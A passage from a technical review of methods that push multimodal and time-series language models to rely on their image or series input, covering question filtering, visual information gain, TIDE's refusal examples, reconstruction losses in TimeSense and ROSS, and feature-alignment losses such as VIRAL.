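The gap between the last two columns is hard to attribute to filtering. The model trained on all questions is Video-R1, an existing model that also had supervised training before the reinforcement learning. A supervised version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the same comparison scored only 50.9% with 16 frames, so the supervised training could explain why Video-R1 did worse than the model it started from. The comparison also lacks a model trained on a random 69% of the questions.

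The model trained on filtered data led Video-R1 by less on the questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from text (3.5 to 5.0 points) than on the full benchmarks (4.6 to 6.2 points). If filtering had taught the model to use the video, its lead should have been largest on questions that need the video.

The questions a filter drops also depend on the model used to filter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model in training, could answer 15% of the retained questions from the text. But without the image or video, it failed 54% of the dropped questions on a test that required the right answer in two option orders, so it might have learned something from many of them. A model that guesses once on each four-option question also gets a quarter of them right by luck, so the filter drops a quarter of the questions that do need the video. Requiring a correct answer in two option orders would cut this to about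 a sixteenth.

Stricter filtering did not clearly help. Zhang and colleagues also dropped questions that at least two of three models could answer from text. A version that kept 161,000 questions scored 57.0% with 16 frames, and one that kept 148,000 scored 55.7%. They attribute the lower score to a loss of variety. The two versions differed only in whether Qwen had to answer correctly with the options in two different orders or four. Under the stated rule, the four-order version should have kept more questions, but it kept fewer, so the comparison is somewhat uncertain.

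### Scoring how much the image helps

Filtering treats each question as either answerable from text or not. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, use a graded score, visual information gain, which also applies to individual words. For token $a_t$ of the reference answer, the gain is

$$g_t=\log p(a_t\mid Q,V,a_{<t})-\log p(a_t\mid Q,\tilde V,a_{<t}),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $V$ is the image, $a_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\tilde V$ is a copy of the image too blurred to interpret. The score for the whole example is the average over its $T$ answer tokens:

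$$\text{VIG}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t.$$

This is how much the clear image lowers the text loss per token. It resembles the conditional mutual information $I(A;V\mid Q)$ for a single example, except that it depends on what information the scoring model can extract. Lee and Hwang calculate it with a model trained on image captions but not yet on questions.

In one example, the reference answer describes a white cat sitting on the floor next to its bowl. The score was 0.923 when the photograph matched, 0.409 when it showed a cat of a different colour and −0.520 when it showed a dog. The word "white" had a gain of 3.59, and "the" had 0.03.

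Lee and Hwang keep the 70% of examples with the highest scores. Their lowest score becomes the threshold $\tau$, and only tokens with $g_t\ge\tau$ count in the loss. The other tokens stay in the input as context. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\tau$ was −0.021, so a word like "the" still counted, and the rule mainly removed words that the image made less likely. For the 13-billion-parameter version, $\tau$ was 0.046, and only 21% of the original answer tokens still counted.

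| Test | 7B, all data | 7B, selected | 13B, all data | 13B, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, counting and spatial questions | 59.2% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 62.9% |
| POPE, whether an object is present | 87.1% | 87.5% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Captions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 52.9% | 47.0% | 52.0% | 48.2% |
| Accuracy with a false description in the prompt | 32.1% | 42.3% | 36.8% | 42.9% |

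The last row shows results on the conflict test from Deng and colleagues, which are the best evidence here that the models relied less on text. The 7B model's accuracy without the false description barely changed, so its gain on the test does not come from generally better answers.

The benefit depended on the token rule as well as the choice of examples. On MMBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.5% after training on all the data, 56.0% on a random 70% and 57.6% on the 70% with the highest scores. It reached 66.3% only after the token rule was added. Lee and Hwang write that choosing examples beat full training on all four benchmarks in this comparison, but in their figures it did worse on two. They also report the comparison twice, with figures that differ by up to 4.6 points for the same setting and benchmark. Gains of less than a point, such as those on POPE, are therefore weak evidence of improvement.

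A low score can also mean that the scoring model could not read the image. Selection kept 98% of the examples from OCR-VQA, whose questions involve reading text in images, but only 44% of those from GQA, which asks about everyday photographs. Lee and Hwang attribute the difference to GQA answers often being guessable. But a model trained only on captions may not yet be able to find GQA answers in the pictures, and selection would then discard the examples that could teach it to. Wrong labels can also produce negative scores, so part of the improvement may come from removing mislabeled examples.

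### Selection can reverse the shortcut

Both methods can replace one shortcut with its opposite. In the earlier example, 90% of the series rise and the question always asks for the trend. A filtering model that always answers "rising" is right about every rising series, so the filter drops them all and leaves only falling ones. The answer can then be predicted from the question alone, so the penalty for ignoring the series drops from 0.325 nats to zero.

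Filtering training examples by visual information gain can also leave only one trend in the data. For a model that reads every series perfectly, seeing the series raises the log-probability of the trend word by 0.105 nats when the series rises and 2.30 nats when it falls. Averaged over a 20-token answer, these gains become 0.005 and 0.115 nats per token, so a threshold of 0.046 would keep only the falling series.

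Real training sets mix many kinds of questions, so a model would more likely learn a mild preference for the less obvious answer. A developer can check for this by training a text-only model on some of the selected questions, as Divo and colleagues did for QuAnTS, and testing whether it beats guessing on the rest. Balancing the answers within each question type after filtering would remove the simplest version of the problem.

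### Adding images that call for a refusal

Ahmed and colleagues add examples instead of removing them. Their method, TIDE, pairs each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model is trained to give the usual answer for the correct image and to refuse for the other three, with the explanation that the image is blank or, for the two wrong images, that it does not show what the question is about. The training loss is the ordinary text loss, averaged over the four cases.

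These examples make the image necessary even when the question fully predicts the usual answer. A model that ignores the image has to spread its probability over three responses: the answer (a quarter of cases), the refusal for a blank image (a quarter) and the refusal for a wrong image (half). If the image always reveals which case applies, ignoring it costs at least

$$\tfrac14\ln4+\tfrac14\ln4+\tfrac12\ln2=1.04\ \text{nats per example}.$$

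Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models in 15 runs, repeating three with different random seeds. Before training, the models treated 45.0% to 88.2% of blank or wrong images as valid evidence, compared with 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards.

The improvement depended on the kind of image. Averaged over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate fell from 74% to 0.4% for blank images and from 24% to 3.5% for unrelated ones, but only from 38% to 24% for wrong images of the same kind. The improvement carried over to new subjects. Models trained on nine of the ten subject areas and tested on the tenth had an average rate of 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for models trained on all ten.

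### The cost in false refusals

The trained models also refused questions about valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B originally did this 2.6% of the time. After TIDE, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. Two other models also varied widely between runs:

| Model and run | Invalid images treated as valid | Valid images refused | Accuracy on valid images |
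|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first | 13.5% | 6.2% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-8B, second | 2.9% | 44.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B, first | 13.4% | 5.2% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, second | 5.4% | 22.3% | 45.3% |

The model with the best result in the headline range, 2.9%, refused almost half of the questions it should have answered. Its accuracy before TIDE was 52.9%.

Much of the variation between runs seems to be in how readily the model refuses. A developer can adjust this after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. On development questions, this reduced one Qwen model's false refusals from 29% to 10% but raised the share of invalid images it accepted from 6% to 10%.

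Some false refusals may be unavoidable because of how TIDE labels its examples. As in the removal tests, another patient's X-ray can answer the same question. The model must then learn to answer for one X-ray and refuse for the other, even though nothing in the prompt identifies the patient. Ahmed and colleagues found only two questionable pairs among the 3,000 with wrong images of the same kind. But they looked for matching answers combined with nearly identical questions or images, so they would have missed most cases like this one.

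Results from a preliminary version of TIDE fit this explanation. Across ten subject areas, the model tended to refuse more valid images in the areas where it accepted more wrong images of the same kind, with a rank correlation of 0.82. It refused 49% of valid pathology images but none from a set of questions about text in photographs, where a wrong image is usually easy to recognise.

### Which added examples matter

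Ahmed and colleagues also retrained one Qwen2.5-VL-7B model with different mixtures of examples, leaving out TIDE's separate first stage:

| Training examples | Blank accepted | Same kind accepted | Unrelated accepted | Valid refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% | 49% |
| Valid only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% | 56% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% | 59% |
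| Valid and both wrong kinds | 22% | 15% | 2% | 26% | 47% |
| All four | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% | 52% |
| Valid, blank and random wrong images | 0% | 16% | 1% | 24% | 48% |
| Valid images with answerable and unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% | 57% |

Training on blank images taught the model to recognise blank images and little else, so testing a model only on the kind of invalid image it trained on can be very misleading. Training on refusals also helped little. The model in the last row learned to refuse questions that no picture could answer, such as when it was taken, but still accepted most invalid images. Carefully chosen wrong images worked about as well as random ones, with a difference of less than two points in either direction across three seeds.

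The table also shows that accuracy on valid images was about four points lower after training on all four kinds of example than after training on valid ones alone. Comparing the results only with the original model would miss this difference.

### The theorem covers a different loss

TIDE has a first stage that trains only the projector, and a theorem that motivates it. The theorem concerns a loss that compares the correct image $v_0$ with several wrong ones. For each image $v$, it measures how much the image raises the probability of the reference answer $a$ compared with a blank:

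$$S(v)=\log p(a\mid q,v)-\log p(a\mid q,\text{blank}),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{S(v_0)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}e^{S(v_k)}}.$$

A model that ignores images gives all $K$ of them the same score, so its loss is $\ln K$, while a model that uses them can reach a lower loss. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the images add some information, adding this loss to the text loss ensures that the best solution is not a model that ignores images.

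In the preliminary study, training a model directly with this loss hardly changed the fault. The share of invalid images that the model answered about without expressing doubt fell from 76% to 72%, and for blank images alone it fell from 70% to 66%. The effect on blank images may have been small because the blank term is the same for every candidate and cancels, so the loss does not directly train the model's response to a blank. The loss also contains no refusals for the model to learn. The model did improve at the task the loss trains, since the correct image ranked first for 94% of a sample of training questions, up from 75%. It may have learned to use valid images better, which a test with invalid images would not detect.

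The final recipe uses a different first stage, which the theorem does not cover. This stage trains the projector to make the representation of the correct image similar to that of the question, without using the answer. On its own, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of accepting invalid images from 45% to 73%. In the preliminary study, adding it before the refusal training made no measurable difference (9.4% with it and 9.7% without). The results therefore support adding the examples much more than they support the theorem.

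### Refusing without learning to look

A model can get close to the minimum of TIDE's training loss by checking whether the image suits the question, without reading the answer from it. Suppose a model answers "rising" for every valid series and refuses all other inputs. It incurs the 0.325-nat penalty only on valid examples, which are a quarter of the data, so its average loss is 0.081 nats above the minimum. It would score very well on refusing invalid inputs but be wrong about every falling series.

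TIDE's refusals depend on what the image shows. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred valid images, refusals rose from 22% to 75% in a model trained on the four kinds of example. But SigLIP, a separate image-text matching model, decided when to refuse about as well when used as a filter in front of the original Qwen model. On the same questions, both methods accepted 6% of invalid images as valid evidence, while the filter rejected 26% of valid images and TIDE rejected 29%. However, training preserved more correct answers, 45% compared with 38% for the filter.

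There is little evidence that TIDE helps models read valid images. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. TIDE is therefore better suited to handling missing or wrong images than to correcting a model that neglects the right one. To correct that neglect, training should pair each question with two images that have different answers, as in VQA v2, so that the model has to read both images to get both answers right.

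## Training the model to reconstruct its input

Better training examples raise the loss when a model ignores the signal, but that loss still measures only the text output. Developers can add a reconstruction loss on the signal's own tokens, which trains the model to recover the image or time series from its internal states. Discarding the signal then raises the loss even when the model can predict the answer from the question. A hospital whose heart recordings are nearly all normal could add this loss without collecting new data, because each recording serves as its own target.

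### From patches back to values

TimeSense, the time-series model from Zhang and colleagues, combines this loss with ordinary training on text answers. For a series of 256 measurements, it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the series into 32 tokens, each covering eight values and their indices, and the language model processes them together with the text.
2. After the last layer, the states at the text positions predict words as usual. The states at the 32 series positions go to a decoder, another small network.
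3. The decoder turns each state into eight values, independently of the other states. Joining the pieces in order gives a reconstructed series $\hat x$.
4. The loss compares $\hat x$ with the original series $x$, both in values and in frequencies, and adds the result to the text loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\|\hat x-x\|_2^2+\|\mathcal{F}(\hat x)-\mathcal{F}(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the discrete Fourier transform, which expresses a series of length $L$ as a sum of waves. The coefficient for frequency $k$ is $\sum_t x_t e^{-2\pi i kt/L}$.

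Gradients from the added loss terms reach the encoder through the series positions, so they do not depend on how much the answer positions attend to the series. The loss also forces the model to keep the data. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the values in the tenth patch are not available before the tenth series position. Unless the model can predict those values from earlier input, a low reconstruction error means that the tenth position retained them through every layer.

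### What the frequency term adds

Zhang and colleagues added the frequency term because small errors at individual points contribute little to the mean squared error, especially beside the text loss. They wanted the model to capture rapid variations as well. The printed formula cannot favour rapid variations, however. If $e=\hat x-x$ is the error and $E_k$ is its Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$, then

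$$\sum_{k}|E_k|^2=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}e_te_s\sum_{k}e^{-2\pi i k(t-s)/L}=L\sum_t e_t^2,$$

because the sum over $k$ is $L$ when $t=s$ and zero otherwise. This is Parseval's theorem. The two reconstruction terms therefore add up to

$$(1+L)\,\|\hat x-x\|_2^2.$$

For a series of 256 values, the frequency term multiplies the reconstruction loss and its gradient by 257. The gradient keeps the same direction, so errors in rapid variations count no more than before relative to other errors. If the software scales the transform to preserve the sum of squares, the factor is 2. *FreDN* (An, You and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that, for forecasting models, squared errors in time and in frequency differ only by a constant factor.

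Zhang and colleagues cite *FreDF* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) for the idea, but *FreDF* uses a different loss. It trains forecasting models to minimize the sum of the absolute sizes of the frequency errors. It doesn't square the errors because low frequencies are often several orders of magnitude stronger than high ones, which makes a squared loss unstable.

The choice affects which errors matter. Take the earlier series of 12 values with a spike of 41, and suppose that one reconstruction misses the spike by 16 but is otherwise perfect, while another has the right shape but is 4.62 too low everywhere:

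| Error | Squared, in values | Squared, in frequencies | Absolute, in frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike missed by 16 | 256 | 3,072 | 192 |
| Every value 4.62 too low | 256 | 3,072 | 55 |

Both squared losses weight the two errors equally. The absolute frequency loss weights the missed spike about 3.5 times as heavily as the constant offset, because a spike spreads over all 12 frequencies and a constant offset affects only one. An and colleagues add that the gradient of this loss has the same size at every frequency, however small the error there.

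Zhang and colleagues do not link to any code, so it is unclear whether their frequency term uses squares. Without the term, accuracy at locating change points in a single series fell from 98% to 82%, but this result is hard to interpret. If they used squares, removing the term only reduced the weight on the reconstruction loss. A run that multiplies the error in values by $1+L$, with no transform, would show whether the higher accuracy came from comparing frequencies or from the heavier weight.

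### Removing parts of TimeSense

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the 14-billion-parameter model without the reconstruction module, and again without the indices:

| Task | Full model | No frequency term | No reconstruction | No indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trend, one series | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Highest or lowest value, one series | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Spikes, one series | 95% | 80% | 58% | 80% |
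| Change points, one series | 98% | 82% | 87% | 87% |
| Change points, several series | 97% | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| Dividing a series into segments | 88% | 74% | 71% | 79% |
| Comparing trends in two series | 84% | 70% | 63% | 28% |
| Relative size of successive changes | 84% | 73% | 39% | 15% |
| Anomalies under a rule set by the user | 82% | 63% | 51% | 52% |

Training the model to reconstruct its input made a large difference on most tasks that depend on detail, but no difference on tasks about the overall trend. We would expect this if training on text alone had taught the model little beyond the general shape of a series.

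The indices mattered more than reconstruction for comparing trends and successive changes, probably because these comparisons require knowing where each trend starts and ends. Zhang and colleagues also found that reconstructions were worse without the indices, so some of the damage in the last column may come from poorer reconstruction.

Unexpectedly, the model that reconstructed only values scored 82% on change points in a single series, below the 87% of the model with no reconstruction. The table gives one score per setting and no measure of variation between training runs, so a five-point difference may be noise. The fall from 84% to 39% is too large to dismiss as noise.

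The reconstruction loss was not enough for a smaller model. TimeSense-7B scored 98% on the overall trend but 5% on change points in a single series, 19% on segments and 23% on spikes. The 14B model did far better on all three even without reconstruction. The 7B model may have failed to preserve the series, or preserved it but been unable to use it. Zhang and colleagues do not report its reconstruction error, which would help distinguish these explanations.

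The training data did not cover seasonality or volatility. On existing questions about these features, with series of 512 points, TimeSense-14B scored 65% for seasonality and 69% for volatility, while the 7B model scored 27% and 17%. There are no results on these questions for a model trained without reconstruction, so it is unclear whether the reconstruction loss helps with unfamiliar features.

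### Reconstructing images by removing noise

*Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had already applied the idea to images with a method called ROSS, which scores the model's outputs at the image positions by how well they help recover the picture.

The simplest way to train a model to reconstruct an image is to have it predict the pixels. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours contains 588 numbers, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a model could remove much of the error by getting the patch's average colour right. Much of the remaining error would come from fine texture, which few questions are about. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that predicting pixels helped less than predicting latent features, the compressed description of a picture produced by an autoencoder (a network trained to compress pictures and restore them).

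Predicting exact latent features also worked less well than removing noise from them. During training, ROSS takes the picture's clean features $z_0$ from a frozen autoencoder and mixes them with random noise $\epsilon$. The result is $z_t$, where $t$ sets the amount of noise. A small network $J$, the denoiser, then predicts the noise from $z_t$, $t$ and the language model's outputs $h$ at the image positions:

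$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|J(z_t,t,h)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2.$$

The noisier $z_t$ is, the less information it contains about the picture, and the more the denoiser has to rely on $h$. Training therefore pushes the language model to keep a description of the picture in $h$, but doesn't require $h$ to reproduce exact values. The language model always receives the clean picture. The denoiser adds about 10% to training time and isn't needed when the model answers questions.

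Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the loss with two language models and two vision encoders. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks in all four combinations. The gains were 0.2 to 0.9 points on POPE (the object-presence test), 1.9 to 6.9 points on questions about charts, and 8.0 to 12.7 points on MMVP.

MMVP is the most relevant of these. It has 150 pairs of pictures that CLIP encodes similarly but that differ in a visible detail. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so the gain of 12 to 19 pairs is evidence that the models used more of the information in the images.

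A second experiment compared reconstruction with image generation. The researchers started from a model that scored 32.0% on MMVP. Applying the reconstruction loss to about 102,000 captioned pictures, an eighth of the training examples, raised the score to 37.3%. When they instead turned the same captions into requests to generate a picture, the score fell to 30.0%. Extra visual training alone is therefore not enough. The reconstruction loss seems to help because it acts on the image tokens that the model has to interpret.

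The clearest sign that the reconstruction loss helps models use their inputs better comes from depth maps, which record the distance to each part of a scene. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained two models on photographs with depth maps, one with the reconstruction loss (ROSS) and one without. On a test of spatial questions, adding the depth map to the photograph raised the ROSS model's accuracy from 57.7% to 66.1%. The other model's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, even though it had also been trained with depth maps. The test is small, though, and judging by the percentages, one of its five categories has only about 20 questions.

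### Which targets help

ROSS worked best with features from an autoencoder built to reconstruct images accurately. Features from encoders trained to classify images or match them with text helped less. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features preserve the most detail.

Later work found nearly the opposite. *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict discrete image tokens of two kinds, one encoding appearance and the other meaning. Predicting appearance tokens lowered average accuracy over 14 benchmarks from 46.8% to 45.0%. Predicting meaning tokens raised it to 49.8%, calculated from the 14 individual scores (the paper's printed average is 51.3%). Predicting both gave 48.5%.

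The difference may come from how much work the language model has to do. In ROSS, the denoiser can fill in fine detail from the partly noisy features, whereas predicting appearance tokens leaves more of that work to the language model and may divert it from answering questions. With the same training data, predicting meaning tokens averaged 40.8% on five benchmarks and ROSS averaged 40.6%, so the two complete methods performed about equally well. Preserving more detail is not always better, and the right target depends on which component predicts it.

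### Keeping the signal without using it

A reconstruction loss requires the model to keep the signal but not to use it in its answers. A patch has only eight values, and an internal state has thousands of components, so the model could carry those values to the decoder in a small part of the state and ignore that part when it answers. In the earlier example, where 90% of series rise, it would reconstruct every series perfectly but still answer "rising" every time. Its text loss would still be 0.325 nats above the minimum, so adding the reconstruction loss would not have raised the penalty for ignoring the series.

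TimeSense makes this solution easy to reach because each state has to reproduce only its own patch, which the model can do by copying. The decoder also takes its input from the last layer's output, which no answer position can attend to.

The reconstruction loss can still help the model learn to use the series. In the small model of gradient starvation, an untrained encoder and a near-zero weight on the series could keep each other from improving. Reconstruction trains the encoder even when the weight is zero, which could allow both to improve. If this is how the loss works, its benefit should shrink when the model trains on more data with the text loss. The meaning tokens fit this prediction, since their gain fell from 3.0 to 0.6 points when Wang, Song and colleagues trained on two million examples per stage instead of about 600,000. But the larger datasets also contained different examples.

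Parker and colleagues found that better reconstruction need not produce better answers when they compared encoders for small versions of their time-series language model. Their standard encoder comes from an autoencoder with a penalty that keeps its features smooth and compact. Removing the penalty cut reconstruction error by 97%, but accuracy on questions about heart recordings fell from 55.9% to 54.0%. Halving the patch length also improved reconstruction but lowered accuracy to 54.1%. The differences in accuracy are small, and this reconstruction took place before the features entered the language model.

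Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, found a similar separation inside a model. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that produce extra internal vectors before answering, using an auxiliary loss to pull these vectors towards the features of the relevant part of the picture. The two versions whose vectors matched those features best scored 57% on a visual search test, while the other three scored 70% to 72%. Replacing the vectors with zeros, noise or vectors from another question changed accuracy by about four points at most. In the standard version, a probe identified the correct answer 33% of the time from the vectors and 69% of the time from the state that produces the answer.

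The models had therefore mostly bypassed the vectors that the loss was meant to improve. Zhang, Fang and Liang conclude that the loss affected accuracy by changing parameters shared across the whole model. The models could easily bypass the vectors because the original image tokens were still available. In TimeSense, the series tokens are the only source of the series, so an answer that follows the data must use them, but it doesn't have to use the same components that the decoder relies on.

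A model can't reconstruct a damaged input just by copying it. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) add noise to some image tokens and mask others before they enter the language model, then train the model to recover the clean features. For a masked patch, it has to infer them from the patches that came before. The decoder that predicts these features is attached to a middle layer, so later layers can still use the restored states. Parikh and colleagues report better accuracy on standard benchmarks and on degraded images. But *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained to recover missing patches may take a shortcut and produce nearly identical features for every patch. Parikh and colleagues add losses that keep the patches' features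 distinct.

Even a harder reconstruction task does not guarantee use. Testing for use requires two models that differ only in the reconstruction loss, and three measurements:

- **Retention.** The researcher freezes both models and trains a new decoder on the states of each. The model without the loss may already preserve the series well enough.
- **Answers to a changed series.** The researcher replaces each series with a realistic one that has a different correct answer, and counts how often each model gives the new answer.
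- **Dependence on the retained values.** In a layer that the answer positions can still attend to, the researcher finds the components from which a decoder recovers the series, and exchanges only those components between two runs with different series. The answers should change with them.

A model that improves only on the first measurement has learned to store the series but not to use it. If it also improves on the second, the loss has improved the model's use of the series, but possibly by changing shared parameters. The third measurement would link the improvement to the values that the loss preserved. TimeSense's better scores on detailed questions suggest the second kind of improvement, but the other two measurements are needed to establish how the loss produced it.

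### Choosing the weight

The weight $\lambda$ on the reconstruction loss sets how much that loss counts relative to the text loss. Parker and colleagues searched for values and chose 1.0 for text, 0.5 for the series and 0.1 for its scale. ROSS adds its two losses without weights, and Zhang, Fang and Liang used a weight of 0.1. These weights do not transfer between models because they depend on the units of each loss.

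A developer should therefore put the loss on a fixed scale first. If they normalise each series to a standard deviation of 1 and average the squared error over its values, predicting the mean everywhere gives a loss of 1, and a loss of 0.1 means the model has recovered 90% of the variance. TimeSense's printed formula has no such scale because it sums the error over the values and multiplies by $1+L$. A series of 256 points therefore contributes about 16 times as much as one of 64 points with the same average error.

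The sizes of the gradients give a starting value. If $g_{\text{text}}$ and $g_{\text{rec}}$ are the gradients of the two unweighted losses on the parameters they share, then

$$\lambda=r\,\frac{\|g_{\text{text}}\|}{\|g_{\text{rec}}\|}$$

makes the reconstruction gradient a fraction $r$ of the text gradient. *V-Co* (2026), a study of image generation, suggests keeping an auxiliary loss secondary. In the settings it describes, gradients in the main branch were about two to four times as large as those in the auxiliary branch, which corresponds to an $r$ between 0.25 and 0.5. With gradient sizes of 2 for text and 8 for reconstruction, $\lambda$ would be between 0.06 and 0.13. Image generation is a different task, so this is only a first guess. The ratio also changes during training, because the gradient of a squared error shrinks as the reconstruction improves.

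From there, the developer can train short runs with larger and smaller weights, including zero, and compare their accuracy on questions where changing the series changes the right answer. An absolute frequency loss needs its own weight in these runs. Wang, Pan and colleagues tune both that weight and the learning rate, because the time and frequency losses differ by orders of magnitude. Reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing among the runs, since Parker and colleagues' most accurate reconstructions did not give the most accurate answers. If a higher weight improves the reconstruction but not the answers, the lower weight is better.

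## Other ways to supervise image tokens during training

A reconstruction loss trains the model to keep its input, including details that few questions are about. Developers can instead train the image tokens to predict other targets, such as features from a separate vision model or the names of objects in the picture. Some of these targets need labels, and some need far more computation than others. Like reconstruction, they train the model to keep information but don't guarantee that its answers will depend on it.

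### Matching a separate vision model

Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, add a loss halfway through the language model. Their method, VIRAL, takes the state $h_i^l$ of image token $i$ at layer $l$ and compares it with the feature $y_i$ that a frozen vision encoder produces for the same patch. A small network $P$ first converts the state to the length of that feature:

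$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(P(h_i^l),\,y_i\right).$$

The loss is lowest when every converted state points in the same direction as its target. The targets come from DINOv2, the encoder trained only on images. VIRAL needs no labels, and the finished model runs without DINOv2 or $P$.

Yoon and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 models with and without this loss, using four combinations of language model and encoder. With the loss, accuracy was 2.6 to 6.0 points higher on MMVP, the test with paired pictures, and 1.5 to 3.8 points higher on the counting and spatial questions in CV-Bench. On POPE, the object-presence test, the change ranged from −1.0 to +1.7 points. Some of these differences may be noise, since one model without the loss scored 52.8% on CV-Bench after 5,000 training steps and 56.8% when training ended 195 steps later.

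A shuffling test gives better evidence that the models used more of the picture. Yoon and colleagues asked 788 spatial questions with the image tokens in their original order and again in random order. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder and the tokens in order, the model trained with VIRAL answered 436 correctly and the model trained without it answered 374. Both answered 353 correctly when the tokens were shuffled, so the whole gain depended on token order. The result with CLIP is less clear, because VIRAL added 14 correct answers with ordered tokens but reduced the number by 14 with shuffled ones. That model may partly have become more easily disrupted by shuffling.

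The loss worked best at layer 16 of a 32-layer model. At layer 20 and every later layer tested, accuracy on CV-Bench and MMVP was lower than without the loss. Applying it to layers 14 to 18 together reduced accuracy on CV-Bench to 49.6%, seven points below the ordinary model.

VIRAL's loss can make details that the image encoder preserved easier to use, but it cannot recover details the encoder missed, because the language model still receives only that encoder's features. If CLIP encoded two pictures identically, their image tokens would be identical too, even if DINOv2 encoded them differently.

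### Predicting the model's own initial features

The target can also come from the model itself. Wang and colleagues, who found that image detail becomes harder to read in the middle layers, train a middle layer to predict the image tokens as they entered the language model. Their predictive regularisation uses the same kind of loss as VIRAL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(f(h_i^l),\,\text{sg}(h_i^0)\right).$$

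Here $f$ is a two-layer network, and $\text{sg}$ treats the target as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. The loss is applied to layer 16 of Vicuna or layer 14 of Qwen2.5, with a weight of 0.5. It needs no labels or second vision model.

The gains varied with the model. Vicuna with a frozen CLIP encoder improved on all nine benchmarks, including by 0.7 points on GQA (questions about everyday photographs) and 4.3 points on MMStar (a general test). Qwen2.5 with the same encoder got slightly worse on three of the nine. Across six combinations of language model and encoder, the change on MMVP ranged from one fewer correct pair to five more, out of 150.

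Wang and colleagues also compared targets for the loss. MMVP accuracy with Vicuna and CLIP was 20.0% without the loss, 22.0% with the model's own initial tokens as the target, 28.7% with DINOv2 features and 32.7% with CLIP's features from before the projector. They still prefer the initial tokens, which did slightly better on most of the other benchmarks. Many projectors also merge neighbouring patches, so features from before the projector don't match the image tokens one to one.

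Yoon and colleagues also used CLIP's features as a target, at the same layer of the same language model, but MMVP accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, compared with 12.7 for the other group. The two groups' ordinary models also scored differently, at 28.2% and 20.0%. Gains on MMVP therefore seem to depend heavily on details of training and testing, so comparing them across papers is unreliable.

Predictive regularisation also gives the model an easy way to lower the loss, which is to change its image tokens less from layer to layer. This would preserve detail, but would not by itself help the model find the relevant part of the image when answering.

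### Attaching words to image tokens

With labels, developers can train an image token to represent what its patch shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DV-SFT*, do this for pictures that contain text. Software finds each printed word, and the image token at the word's bottom-right corner gets the word as its label. The added loss is the ordinary text loss, applied at the labelled image tokens:

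$$-\log P\left(w_i\mid \text{image tokens up to } i\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the first text token of the word. The method acts on the final output and adds no network. For some of the training data, Zhao and colleagues drew documents themselves, placing the words on the patch grid so that the labels were exact. Labels covered between 7% and 31% of the image tokens, depending on the dataset.

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data were small. Across three models, average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the kinds of documents used in training and by 0.1 to 1.0 points on four other benchmarks. The models also transcribed text more accurately, and the gain was larger for random word sequences than for news articles. Random words are hard to predict from the surrounding text, so this suggests the models had become better at reading the image. On MME, a general test, accuracy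 fell by 0.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and rose by 0.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The image loss needed a very small weight because it started out much larger than the text loss, averaging 24.3 in the smaller model compared with 0.98. With the chosen weight of 0.002, it contributed about 5% as much as the text loss, and much larger weights made the answers worse. The vision encoder mixes information between patches, so Zhao and colleagues also softened the labels, giving each one 70% of the weight and spreading the rest over the other words in the picture. Without this softening, the method barely beat ordinary fine-tuning.

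Ordinary photographs are harder to label, because one patch can show a dog, its fur and part of a sofa. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki use masks, which mark the patches that belong to a named object. In the language model's last layer, they measure the angle $\alpha$ between an image token's state and the vector that the model uses to score the object's name as an output word. The penalty for a patch of the object is

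$$g(\alpha)=\frac{\cos m-\cos(\alpha+m)}{1+\cos m},\qquad m=0.5\ \text{radians}.$$

Patches outside the object get the penalty $1-g(\alpha)$, which pushes them away from the word. The loss adds the average penalties of the two groups, so a small object counts as much as a large background. The margin $m$ keeps the correction from fading as a token approaches the right direction, where the slope of the penalty would fall to zero if $m=0$.

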